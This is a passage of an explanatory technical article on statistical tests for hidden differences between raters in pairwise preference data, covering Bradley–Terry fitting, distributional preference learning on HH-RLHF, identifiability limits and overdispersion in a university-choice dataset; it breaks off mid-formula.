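# Statistical tests for hidden differences between raters in human preference data

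## What unobserved heterogeneity is, and what traces it leaves in preference data

Preference data are records of which options people chose. Marketing researchers use them to predict sales, psychologists to measure tastes, and AI developers to train chatbots to give answers people like. The usual statistical models treat every choice as the result of one shared set of preferences plus chance. If the data include a variable that accounts for a difference between people, such as age or country, an analyst can add it to the model. Unobserved heterogeneity means differences in preferences between people, or between occasions, that no recorded variable captures. Statisticians have tests for it, but whether a test can work depends mostly on what the data collectors recorded.

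In comparison data, a rater (a person who gives a preference judgement) sees two options and picks one. In work on language models, the options are normally two responses to the same prompt, and the prompt and its two responses make up one item. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the typical dataset as a list of triplets (the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response), which do not identify the rater.

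Demonstration data record what people chose over time in their own lives, such as the brand of coffee a household bought each week or the occupation a young man worked in each year. Nobody presented these people with a pair of options, so the analyst has to work out what else they could have chosen. The advantage of such records is that they usually keep each person's choices together.

### One score per option

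Ernst Zermelo proposed the standard model for comparisons in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each option has a single score s, and the probability that a rater picks a over b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(a) − s(b))))

The log-odds of choosing a over b equal the difference in their scores, s(a) − s(b). The probability of choosing a is 50% when the difference is zero and 80% when it is 1.39. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

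A reward model applies the same formula with a neural network in place of a table of scores. The network takes a prompt and a response and returns a number r. Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability of the observed choices by minimising the sum of −log P(preferred over rejected) across all triplets. Since the network computes scores from text, it can also score responses that no rater saw. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

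Pukdee and colleagues prove that one set of scores can reproduce a pattern of choices if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their numbers. For three responses, this means that the odds of a over b, multiplied by the odds of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c. If the condition fails, training still returns a reward model without warning. This is the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true win rates, with more weight on the pairs that raters compared more often.

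### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a preference judgement but is not an input to the fitted model. Their example is an imagined chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from richer families and have no interest in the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it. Income is the hidden context here because it affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. The model is fitted to win rates averaged over richer and poorer users, and a Bradley–Terry fit to such averages ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule.

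Differences between raters, like those between rich and poor students, are the most obvious source of hidden context. Instructions are another, since a developer may ask some raters to prefer the more helpful response and others to prefer the safer one, then pool the votes. Raters can also interpret the same instruction differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Hidden context can also be information the dataset omits, such as the date when preferences vary with the day of the week.

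A single rater's state can also change. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, three times and had given it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They picked this extreme case from among the inconsistent ones, so the overall rate is more informative. Of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges scored by the same rater, 136 had scores that differed by at least 15 points.

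### Three explanations of an even split

Suppose half the raters of an item prefer the longer response and half prefer the shorter one. Random error could produce this split, because fatigue or a careless click can change a rater's answer from one moment to the next. Item ambiguity could also produce it, if the responses are equally good or the prompt is so vague that any rater would be unsure, but raters have to choose anyway. Or there could be rater types, groups of raters who share the same preferences, and two of these types could have opposite preferences.

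The right response to the split depends on which of these is true, and *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) recommends an action for each. If the cause is noise, the analyst should average it away. If the split is stable, the developer should consider personalising the chatbot. If raters have no real preference, someone should ask a better question or let them abstain.

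Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the error in a label as a sum of three terms: the item's difficulty, the rater's stable tendency, and situational noise that varies between sessions. In their example, two people check factual claims on two occasions. On a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, one person answers "true" both times and the other "false" both times, because they differ in medical knowledge. On the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, one person answers "true" twice and the other switches from "true" to "false" on a bad day. Anyone who saw only the second occasion would find one "true" and one "false" on each claim, and couldn't tell whether the raters disagreed because of their knowledge or because one was having a bad day.

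Prompt ambiguity and rater types are harder to separate than these examples suggest. A vague prompt may divide raters consistently, with some always reading it as a request for detail and others never doing so. For statistical purposes, a preference counts here as a difference between raters if the same person would lean the same way again, whatever caused it.

### Why one anonymous vote per rater is uninformative

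An invented case makes the problem exact. There are two equally large rater types. Raters of the long-preferring type choose the longer answer with probability 0.8, and raters of the short-preferring type choose it with probability 0.2. An analyst draws raters at random, collects one vote from each on a single pair of answers, and keeps no names. The probability that a vote goes to the longer answer is

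0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Each vote is then equivalent to the flip of a fair coin. Each rater's own coin is loaded, but the analyst does not know which way, and a random mixture of coin flips is itself a coin flip. The votes would have the same probabilities if nobody cared about length and everyone picked at random.

With other kinds of measurement, the mixture would be visible. If one group averaged 150 centimetres in height and another 190, the pooled heights would form two humps. A vote has only two possible values, so its average determines its whole distribution, including its variance. In the two-type case the variance of a vote is 0.25, of which 0.16 is chance within a type and 0.09 is the difference between types. In the population of random pickers the variance is also 0.25, but all of it is chance. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) derives the general result that the share of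 m independently sampled raters who vote one way has variance p(1 − p)/m, where p is the average preference, however much individual raters differ. With 100 raters and an even split, the standard deviation is five percentage points in either population.

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, here that all raters share the same choice probabilities. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from what it predicts as the one observed. Analysts commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability that a test detects a departure of a given size when it is present. A useful test has power well above its false-alarm rate, and its power grows with the data. Given single anonymous votes on one pair, any test with a 5%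 false-alarm rate has only 5% power to detect the two types, even with ten million votes, because the votes have the same distribution whether or not the two types exist. Saravanan and colleagues state that when two populations produce the same distribution of votes in this way, every test errs at least half the time in one of them.

A reward model with no other evidence would give the long and the short answer equal scores. Those scores predict the pooled vote perfectly but don't describe any individual rater correctly.

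### Dependence between the votes of one rater

Now suppose each rater votes on two pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and the preference for length carries over from one pair to the other. A rater picks the longer answer both times with probability 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34. Picking the shorter answer both times is equally likely, which leaves 0.32 for one of each. If everyone picked at random, the figures would be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. One vote now helps predict the other, because a rater who chose the longer answer in one pair will choose it in the other 68% of the time.

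The surplus of 0.34 over 0.25 is 0.09, the variance between types that was invisible before. The effect grows with more votes per rater. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto (2015) give the variance of a count of m votes when the underlying probability differs from person to person. It is the ordinary chance variance plus a term proportional to m(m − 1), so the excess "can't be detected if m = 1". With ten votes per rater in the two-type case, the number of long answers chosen has a variance of 10.6, against 2.5 if all raters were alike. Statisticians call this excess overdispersion.

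An analyst can test for hidden differences between raters with as few as two votes from each of many raters, as long as the data record which votes came from the same person. A random code can replace the person's name. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that with anonymous data, no estimator in a very broad class can recover how much rater types differ in the strength of their preference for one response over another. They also show that pairs of votes linked to the same person are enough to recover it.

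A rater's votes can be dependent for reasons other than differences in taste. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) notes that votes are independent when a different person makes each comparison, and that several votes from one person probably are not. But votes can cluster by rater even when raters have identical tastes, for example if one rater gets a batch of programming questions, where long answers tend to be better, and another gets a batch of greetings. Assigning items at random addresses this problem, as does having several raters judge the same items and comparing their votes on each item. Demonstration data have a version of this problem that random assignment cannot fix once the data are collected. A household that buys the same coffee all year may love it or may buy it out of habit.

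### Win rates that no set of scores can fit

Anonymous votes can reveal something about hidden differences between raters only when they cover several pairs. For example, the two-type case could include a third, very long answer. Long-preferring raters choose it over the long answer with probability 0.8. Short-preferring raters find both too long and choose between them at random. If each type follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, long-preferring raters pick the very long answer over the short one 94% of the time, and short-preferring raters do so 20% of the time.

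Across both types of rater combined, the very long answer beats the long one 65% of the time, and the long one beats the short one 50% of the time. A single set of scores would have to rate the long and short answers equally, so the very long answer should also beat the short one 65% of the time. It actually wins 57% of the time. The combined preferences therefore don't fit the model, even though each type's preferences do. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

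Detecting this trace requires at least three options, with enough votes on each pair to estimate its win rate, but it does not require rater identities. Fang and colleagues count the testable constraints by subtracting the Bradley–Terry model's n − 1 free scores from the n(n − 1)/2 win rates among n options. Two options leave no constraints, three leave one (the one that fails above), and six leave ten. Reward-model data often fail the three-option requirement because a prompt has only two responses.

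Differences between raters can also easily disappear from the pooled data. Suppose the short-preferring raters disliked extra length as steadily as the others liked it, choosing the very long answer over the long one only 20% of the time. Every pooled win rate would then be 50%, and giving all the answers equal scores would fit perfectly. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that raters agree. A bad fit doesn't prove that they differ either, because a single person could in principle have preferences that run in a circle, as in Fang and colleagues' example of rock–paper–scissors.

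### Disagreement that repeats on re-asking

The most direct check is to show the same item to the same rater again. In the two-type case, two different raters disagree half the time, while one rater asked twice gives different answers with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates measures only stable disagreement if a rater's repeated answers are independent given their preferences. Here the gap is 0.18, twice the between-type variance of 0.09. The table compares four populations that all split 50/50 on a single vote.

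| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Would answer "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a momentary preference, at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Two types, 0.8 and 0.2 | 50% | 32% | 0% |
| Two types that never waver | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Asking raters the same question again separates hidden rater types from other sources of disagreement, but it doesn't distinguish random error from item ambiguity. Telling those two apart requires a "no preference" button on the form, and even then a rater who feels torn may still pick a side. Comparing answers across items can help with this. If many raters waver on the same few items and are steady on the rest, ambiguity is a more likely cause than random error.

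Re-asking raters the same question can be a powerful test if there are enough raters. If 100 raters answer twice and 68 repeat their first answer, as expected on average in the two-type case, the p-value against random picking is about 0.0002. With 20 raters, a test that rejects random picking when 15 or more repeat their first answer gives a false alarm 2% of the time and has only about 34% power.

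Real raters can be just as inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether chatbot users like answers that draw on remembered facts about them. Ten participants came back after three days, judged the same pairs again, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices where they had first called one response much better, and 17 of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. The match with the invented example is a coincidence, and rater types can't be inferred from it, because identical raters who each favour one response with probability 0.8 would also repeat themselves 68% of the time. Distinguishing rater types from identical raters requires the rate at which different raters agree on the same items, which can't be computed here because each participant judged answers to their own questions.

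Even if a gap appears, the raters may not hold different values. Raters who remember their earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes a random choice look like a firm preference, so the interval between sessions matters. Raters may also differ consistently because they interpret a word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check.

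Few public datasets allow the full comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues report that in the more widely used ones, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines four collections in search of items judged by different groups of raters. MultiPref has four votes on each of its 10,461 comparisons, and some items in MT-Bench have votes from both its creators and outside experts. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. Its data can show that a rater is inconsistent, but not whether another rater would have disagreed. HelpSteer2, in the form Jha examined, contains only aggregated scores with no rater identities.

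## Two labelling goals in one dataset: distributional preference learning on HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is a dataset of preference judgements that Anthropic published in 2022. The name combines its two aims, a helpful and harmless assistant, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot against a reward model. Each record contains a conversation, two candidate final replies from the assistant, and a label showing which one a rater preferred. Each comparison has one label and no rater ID, so an analyst cannot compare two raters on the same item or link one rater's votes across items.

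Anthropic asked its raters to choose the more helpful and honest reply in one part of the data and to identify the more harmful reply in the other. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, since a refusal is usually harmless but rarely helpful. A researcher who merges the two parts and discards the instructions therefore creates a known hidden context on purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the merged data to test distributional preference learning, which trains a reward model to give each response a range of scores instead of a single one. They posted the work in 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

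Most prompts in the helpfulness part were innocent requests, while most in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Reward models trained on the merged data distinguished the two kinds of prompt and scored the replies by the matching goal. To hide the goal, the researchers picked half the comparisons at random and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel them under the opposite goal, so that the prompt no longer showed which goal applied. As a check, they also had it label under the original goal, and it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with Anthropic's raters.

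The failed first attempt suggests that a method that looks for unexplained spread can miss differences between groups of raters when each group judges different kinds of prompts. Suppose doctors judge all the medical prompts in a dataset and students judge the rest. A network can learn each group's preferences from the topic alone, so knowing who the raters were would not improve its predictions, and the method would find no unexplained spread.

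### How Bradley–Terry fitting merges two goals

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to merged data ranks responses by Borda count, the probability that a response is preferred to one drawn at random from the same set.

The proof rests on a property of the best fit. Training adjusts each option's score s(a) until no small change would improve the likelihood, and at that point the model's predicted win rate for the option, averaged over opponents, equals the observed one:

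average over b of 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(a) − s(b)))) = average over b of P(a over b) = Borda(a)

The left-hand side rises with s(a), so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score, and the two rankings are identical. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to Zermelo, who assumed that the choices followed the model. The result also holds when the choices don't follow it, which is the case that matters for hidden context. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the small penalty on large scores that the 2023 version allows.

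An example from the 2023 paper shows how far this ranking can be from what raters value. 60% of raters value option a at 10, and the rest value it at 0. 90% of raters value option b at 3, and the remaining 10%, all of whom value a at 0, value it at 1. Every rater values option c at 2. Each rater always picks the option they value more. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the resulting win rates, with c's score set to zero.

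| Option | Average value to raters | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| b | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| c | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Option a has the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others, but the fitted model ranks b first and predicts that b beats a 54% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the reversal by showing that an option's Borda count equals its percentile rank among all the options, averaged over raters. Raters who value a at 10 raise its Borda count no more than if they valued it at 3.01, because they rank it first either way.

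No other way of fitting the same data would reliably recover the average value. Suppose a is worth 0 to every rater, while b is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the other half. The votes split evenly, and the average value of b is 1. The votes also split evenly if b is worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the other half, but the average value of b is then −1.

The ranking also depends on which responses the developer sampled. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common rater types and three responses, in which doubling the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. From the responses, they estimated how much each of three political groups favoured each of the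 four possible answers. The Borda count ranked one of the middle answers first, but a moderate change in how often each answer appeared as the alternative in a comparison put a different one first. The average score across groups was highest for "not at all likely" regardless of the sampling.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a score for each response that can be set independently of the others. A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so raising one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that such a model can rank a response above one that every rater prefers to it, which the Borda count never does. HH-RLHF reward models therefore follow the Borda ranking only approximately.

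Hidden context can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context shifts each option's value by an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide raters more than others, as option a does in the table. A developer who could measure how much each response divides raters would know which scores to distrust.

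### A distribution of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning is an attempt to measure this. The network returns a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. This distribution is meant to represent the values the response would have under different hidden contexts. To predict a choice between two responses, the model draws one score independently from each distribution and selects the response with the higher score.

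In the mean-and-variance version the distribution is normal, with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), both computed by the network. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, so when a rater prefers a to b the loss is

−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If σ were the same for every response, this would be the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which behaves almost exactly like Bradley–Terry.

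The categorical version drops the bell shape. It fixes ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, and the network gives each response a probability p for each of them. The loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) · p(uⱼ | b) · w(i, j)

where w is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum is just the probability that the score drawn for a beats the score drawn for b, with ties split evenly.

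A single number summarises how much spread the fitted model contains across a dataset:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / ( Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²] )

Var[μ(a)] is the variance of the mean scores across responses, and E[σ(a)²] is the average variance within a response. The formula is based on r² in regression, which is the share of variance that the recorded variables explain. Siththaranjan and colleagues interpret 1 − r² as the share that hidden context causes. An r² of 1 would mean every response has a single definite value.

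The first test of the method used artificial data. The options are numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option is worth a to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth either 2a or nothing, with equal probability. The average value is a throughout, so a model that learned averages would produce a straight line. An ordinary reward model instead followed the Borda count, which is a + 0.1 below the threshold and 0.5a + 0.05 above it. The best option on average, a = 1, therefore gets the same score as a = 0.45. The distributional models correctly returned narrow distributions below 0.8 and wide ones above it.

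This check was easier than the real task. The artificial options are points on a line, and the training data compare each region of the line with every other, whereas a reply in HH-RLHF is typically compared with one other reply. Even in this easier case, the assumption of independent draws is wrong. When the hidden variable makes one high option worthless, it makes them all worthless, and raters then choose between them at random. Option 0.95 therefore beats option 0.85 in 75% of votes. A distributional model with exactly the right distribution for each option would predict 62.5%, because it would often pair a good draw for one option with a worthless draw for the other.

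### The drop in r² on HH-RLHF

For the real data, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model Meta released in 2023, separately on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels and both together.

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, goal hidden | 0.53 | 0.41 |

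Under both versions, r² is lowest when the two goals are mixed, as the researchers hoped. They conclude that the method can consistently measure the effect of hidden context. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that r² fell when they added a large conflict they already knew about.

A developer with a new dataset would have one value of r² and no way to judge it. The value 0.53 appears twice in the table, for the data with a hidden goal in the mean-and-variance column and for data with only one goal in the categorical column. There is no threshold below which r² indicates a problem, and no distribution of the values to expect if all raters had the same preferences, so r² gives no p-value or false-alarm rate. The two single-goal datasets also differ by 0.10 in the categorical column, almost as much as the further drop of 0.12 when the goals are mixed. The paper gives no standard errors,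 so it is hard to know how much retraining the models would change these figures.

Some of the difference between the versions comes from a bonus that the researchers added to the categorical model's training objective to keep the model stable. The bonus rewards spreading probability over many scores, which increases the variance within each response and so reduces r², whether or not there is any hidden context.

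The single-goal models trained on their labels twice and the combined model only once, so that all had about the same number of training steps. A second pass lets a network fit its labels more confidently, which could also raise r² for the single-goal models.

The relabelling creates a more serious difficulty. For prompts from the original helpfulness part, people gave all the helpfulness labels in the merged data and GPT-3.5 gave all the harmlessness labels. For prompts from the harmlessness part, the roles were reversed. Within each part, the hidden difference in goal is therefore also a hidden difference in labeller. People and GPT-3.5 agreed only 63% of the time when they had the same goal, so some of the fall in r² may come from differences between the labellers. Having GPT-3.5 label everything under both goals would have separated the effect of the goal from that of the labeller.

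Random label noise would have a similar effect. Replacing a fifth of the helpfulness labels with coin flips would move every win rate towards 50%. The model could represent this with wider distributions or smaller gaps between the means of competing replies, and either change tends to lower r². Siththaranjan and colleagues would accept this result, because they count a rater's momentary errors as hidden context. But it means r² can't distinguish a dataset with two rater types from one with careless raters.

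### Why one pair per prompt cannot fix the variance

Better controls could remove most of the weaknesses discussed so far, which are specific to this experiment. A deeper problem is that comparison data may not contain the information the method is meant to extract.

The mean-and-variance version is Thurstone's model with unequal variances. With K options, it has K means and K standard deviations. Its predictions stay the same if we add a constant to all the means, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, so it has 2K − 2 free parameters. The data contain one win rate for each pair of options, or K(K − 1)/2 in all.

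| Options compared with each other | Win rates | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 |

Estimating the variances takes at least four options, and having spare win rates to check the model takes at least five. HH-RLHF has two per prompt. If one reply beats the other 69% of the time, the means could be one unit apart with both standard deviations at 1.41, or two units apart with a standard deviation of 4 for one reply, whichever reply that is, and zero for the other. Even an exact win rate would not show which reply, if either, divides raters. Saravanan and colleagues proved a limit for anonymous votes on one pair that holds whatever the shape of the distributions: a 75% win rate is compatible with any variance between raters' choice probabilities from zero to 0.19.

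The network can still learn something about variance by generalising across prompts. Suppose that replies containing a joke beat poor replies 63% of the time and lose to good ones 63% of the time, while good replies almost always beat poor ones. If each kind of reply had a single Bradley–Terry score, good replies would beat poor ones only 74% of the time. The network can fit all three win rates by giving jokes a mean score between the other two and a large standard deviation. Combining prompts provides comparisons that no single prompt contains. This relies on jokes dividing raters to a similar degree across prompts, which the data for any one prompt cannot confirm.

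r² has a further problem that generalisation doesn't solve. Raters only compare replies to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of both replies to one prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. But it can change r², which uses the variance of the means across all responses to all prompts. Suppose two prompts have two replies each, with means of −0.5 and 0.5 for both prompts and every standard deviation equal to 1. Then r² is 0.20. Adding 4 to both means for the second prompt raises r² to 0.81, although the better reply still wins 76% of the time on either prompt. The training data can't determine which version is correct, so r² depends partly on how the network happens to score one prompt's replies relative to another's.

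A rough calculation suggests this matters for the published figures. If the means are normally distributed and all standard deviations are equal, two independent votes on a random pair of responses agree with probability ½ + arcsin(r²)/π. This is 85% for the helpfulness model's r² of 0.89. People and GPT-3.5 agreed on 63% of comparisons when they had the same goal, which corresponds to an r² of about 0.40. The assumptions are crude, but the gap is large. Either the model was overconfident, or much of the variance in the means is between prompts, and raters only compared responses to the same prompt.

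Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser reached a similar limit from a different starting point. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) they use a heteroskedastic Bradley–Terry model, meaning one in which the amount of noise varies, here from prompt to prompt:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)) / q))

In this model r is the reward and q is the noise scale for the prompt. Doubling q and both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, so binary choices identify only the standardised gap, (r(a) − r(b))/q. A near-even split could mean that the replies are almost equally good, or that one is much better and the raters' judgements are very noisy. Comparing more replies to the same prompt helps to estimate differences in variance between them, but no number of replies can identify the overall scale q, because they all share it.

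Asking raters how strongly they prefer one reply to another can help determine the noise scale. Khorasani and colleagues add a known margin for preference strength to the model and prove when it determines the scale. The prompt needs several comparisons, and there must be no way to give each reply a fixed number so that every margin is the difference between two of those numbers. If a rater puts a one step above b, b one step above c and a two steps above c, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce the margins, and the scale remains undetermined. If the rater instead puts a only one step above c, no such numbers exist and the scale can be determined. The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the standardised gaps exactly.

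Most prompts in their training data had only one pair of replies, so they too trained a network to predict the noise scale from features of the prompt. They warn that the predicted scale may reflect annotator uncertainty or an unclear task, but also errors in the reward estimates that have no clear interpretation. They prove that differences in how much reply lengths vary can by themselves make one prompt look noisier than another. The same caution applies to distributional preference learning. Where a network predicts the mean scores badly, a larger variance reduces the training penalty for confident mistakes, so a high σ may mark a response that is hard for the network to score but not for raters.

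Inattention is another possible cause of flat win rates. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models raters who attend to only some of the differences between two options and otherwise fall back on a default, such as choosing the more concise one. Without further restrictions, many combinations of reward, attention and default produce the same choices, and fitting a different kind of reward model does not distinguish between them.

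### Later comparisons and criticisms

In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the co-author who presented the work described detection as the method's main use. He described high variance as a reason to look at the data more carefully and perhaps to record more of the hidden context. Most of the objections don't undermine this use, because someone who reads the hundred responses with the widest distributions will soon see whether they involve a conflict of goals, a vague prompt or a failure of the network, even if r² is inaccurate.

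Later researchers have mostly used distributional preference learning as a baseline. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, train a set of reward models so that each hidden group has one that fits it. Their method recovered the values of both groups on the artificial problem with the threshold at 0.8. Their HH-RLHF results for distributional preference learning are the same figures as in the 2023 paper, and they report no r², so the comparison does not test whether the drop replicates.

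Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues object that the analyst has to choose the form of the distribution in advance, either a normal curve or a suitable set of categories. The table of r² values shows how much this choice matters. They also object that the method doesn't record which group holds which value. Suppose group one values A and B at 1 and C at 0, while group two values A and B at 0 and C at 1. A, B and C then all have the same distribution of values, half ones and half zeros. A robot that does A and then B benefits only group one, while one that does B and then C benefits both groups, but the separate distributions can't distinguish the two cases. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this is less of a problem for chatbots, where a developer may only want to know how risky a single reply is.

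This is a serious loss for detecting rater types, because a type is a pattern across items, such as always preferring the longer answer, and separate distributions for separate responses contain no such pattern. The model does not represent correlation between two responses' values. If a generous rater gives both replies high values and a strict rater gives both low values, the two replies' values rise and fall together, and the difference between them varies less than it would if they were drawn independently. The model can only approximate this by giving the replies smaller variances. One vote per pair is not enough to distinguish correlated values from independent values with smaller variances, although models trained on several labels per item at least have direct evidence of how divided the raters were.

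In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues try to predict what a particular person will prefer. They point out that the 2023 method can represent uncertainty about a reward but can't identify which reward applies to a given user. Their method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula and adds a rater variable z, so the score becomes r(a, z). A second network estimates z from a few comparisons by the same person. On language datasets with conflicting user preferences, they report improvements of 10–25% over earlier methods, including distributional preference learning. The only extra information their method needs is which comparisons came from the same rater, and the public version of HH-RLHF does not provide it.

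## Students comparing universities: overdispersion and rater random effects

Students at the Vienna University of Economics can spend a semester at a partner university abroad. In the 1990s, Dittrich, Hatzinger and Katzenbeisser showed 303 first-year students pairs drawn from six partners and asked which university they would prefer. Each student judged all 15 pairs and could answer "no preference". Unlike HH-RLHF, the data show which answers came from the same student, and they include the student's languages and field of study. The table shows six of the pairs. The last two columns count a "no preference" answer as half a vote for each side.

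| Pair | Chose first | No preference | Chose second | Share for first | Basic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London – Paris | 186 | 26 | 91 | 66% | 66% |
| London – Stockholm | 250 | 19 | 34 | 86% | 84% |
| Paris – Milan | 121 | 32 | 59 | 65% | 63% |
| Milan – St. Gallen | 135 | 28 | 140 | 49% | 47% |
| Milan – Barcelona | 104 | 67 | 132 | 45% | 46% |
| St. Gallen – Stockholm | 155 | 50 | 98 | 59% | 63% |

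Paris–Milan has fewer answers because 91 are missing by accident. Cattelan's basic fit uses Thurstone's model with equal variances, in which P(a over b) = Φ(s(a) − s(b)). With Stockholm's score set to 0, London scores 0.98, Paris 0.56, Barcelona 0.33, St. Gallen 0.33 and Milan 0.24.

This fit treats the 4,454 answers as if 4,454 different people had given them. But a student who speaks Italian may well choose Milan in all five of its comparisons. *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning* (Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis, 2009) fits one model to all the students and tests whether their deviations from it vary with any recorded trait. It then splits the sample on the trait with the strongest evidence and repeats the procedure in each group. The first split was on Italian (p < 0.001), and the students with poor Italian were then split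 on French (p < 0.001). The 60 commerce students with good French but poor Italian ranked Paris above London. The 41 students with good Italian but poor Spanish liked Milan almost as much as London, while the 89 with neither good Italian nor good French put Milan last.

### Why the pooled table fits so well

The oldest check for extra variation is Pearson's chi-square. For a table of win rates it is

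X² = sum over pairs of n × (observed share − predicted share)² / (predicted share × (1 − predicted share))

where n is the number of answers on the pair. An analyst divides X² by its degrees of freedom, the number of win rates minus the number of free scores. If the model is right and the votes are independent, the ratio should be close to 1. Overdispersion pushes it higher.

For the Vienna table, X² is about 5.5 with 15 − 5 = 10 degrees of freedom, a ratio of 0.55. Although the students plainly differ, the pooled data fit a single set of scores slightly better than independent votes would on average.

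There are two reasons for this. First, each student votes only once on each pair, so the variation within a row of the table can't be used to detect differences between students, as with the single anonymous votes discussed earlier. Second, consistent students make the rows agree with each other. Someone who votes at random on three universities will produce a circle (a over b, b over c, c over a) a quarter of the time, but someone with a personal ranking never will. Circles are variation that a set of scores can't fit. If every student followed a personal ranking and all rankings were equally common, the expected ratio for the pooled table would be one third.

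The pooled ratio misses the differences between the 303 students, but it is better at detecting other problems, such as coding errors. According to *CEMS University Choice Data*, the dataset's documentation, the 1998 analysis accidentally reversed every choice between Barcelona and Stockholm, and the researchers published a correction in 2001. Reversing that one pair raises X² from 5.5 to about 60, so the test would have caught the error immediately.

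A high ratio needs the same caution. Hatzinger and Dittrich (2011) demonstrate their software, *prefmod*, with a model of the same data whose X² is 1,203 on 54 degrees of freedom, a ratio of 22. This would be very strong evidence of disagreement if the model were otherwise adequate, but the model has no term for how often students answer "no preference". It therefore predicts that about a third of them will be undecided between two equally popular universities. For St. Gallen and Barcelona, it predicts about 100 undecided students, but there were 25. Errors like this could account for most of the ratio.

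### Counting votes by rater

To detect differences between raters, the counts have to be counts for each rater. In the invented example, where raters choose the longer answer with probability 0.8 or 0.2 depending on their type, 0.09 of a vote's variance of 0.25 lies between the types. Two votes by the same rater therefore have a correlation of 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. For m votes with average probability p and correlation ρ, the variance of a rater's count is

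m × p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

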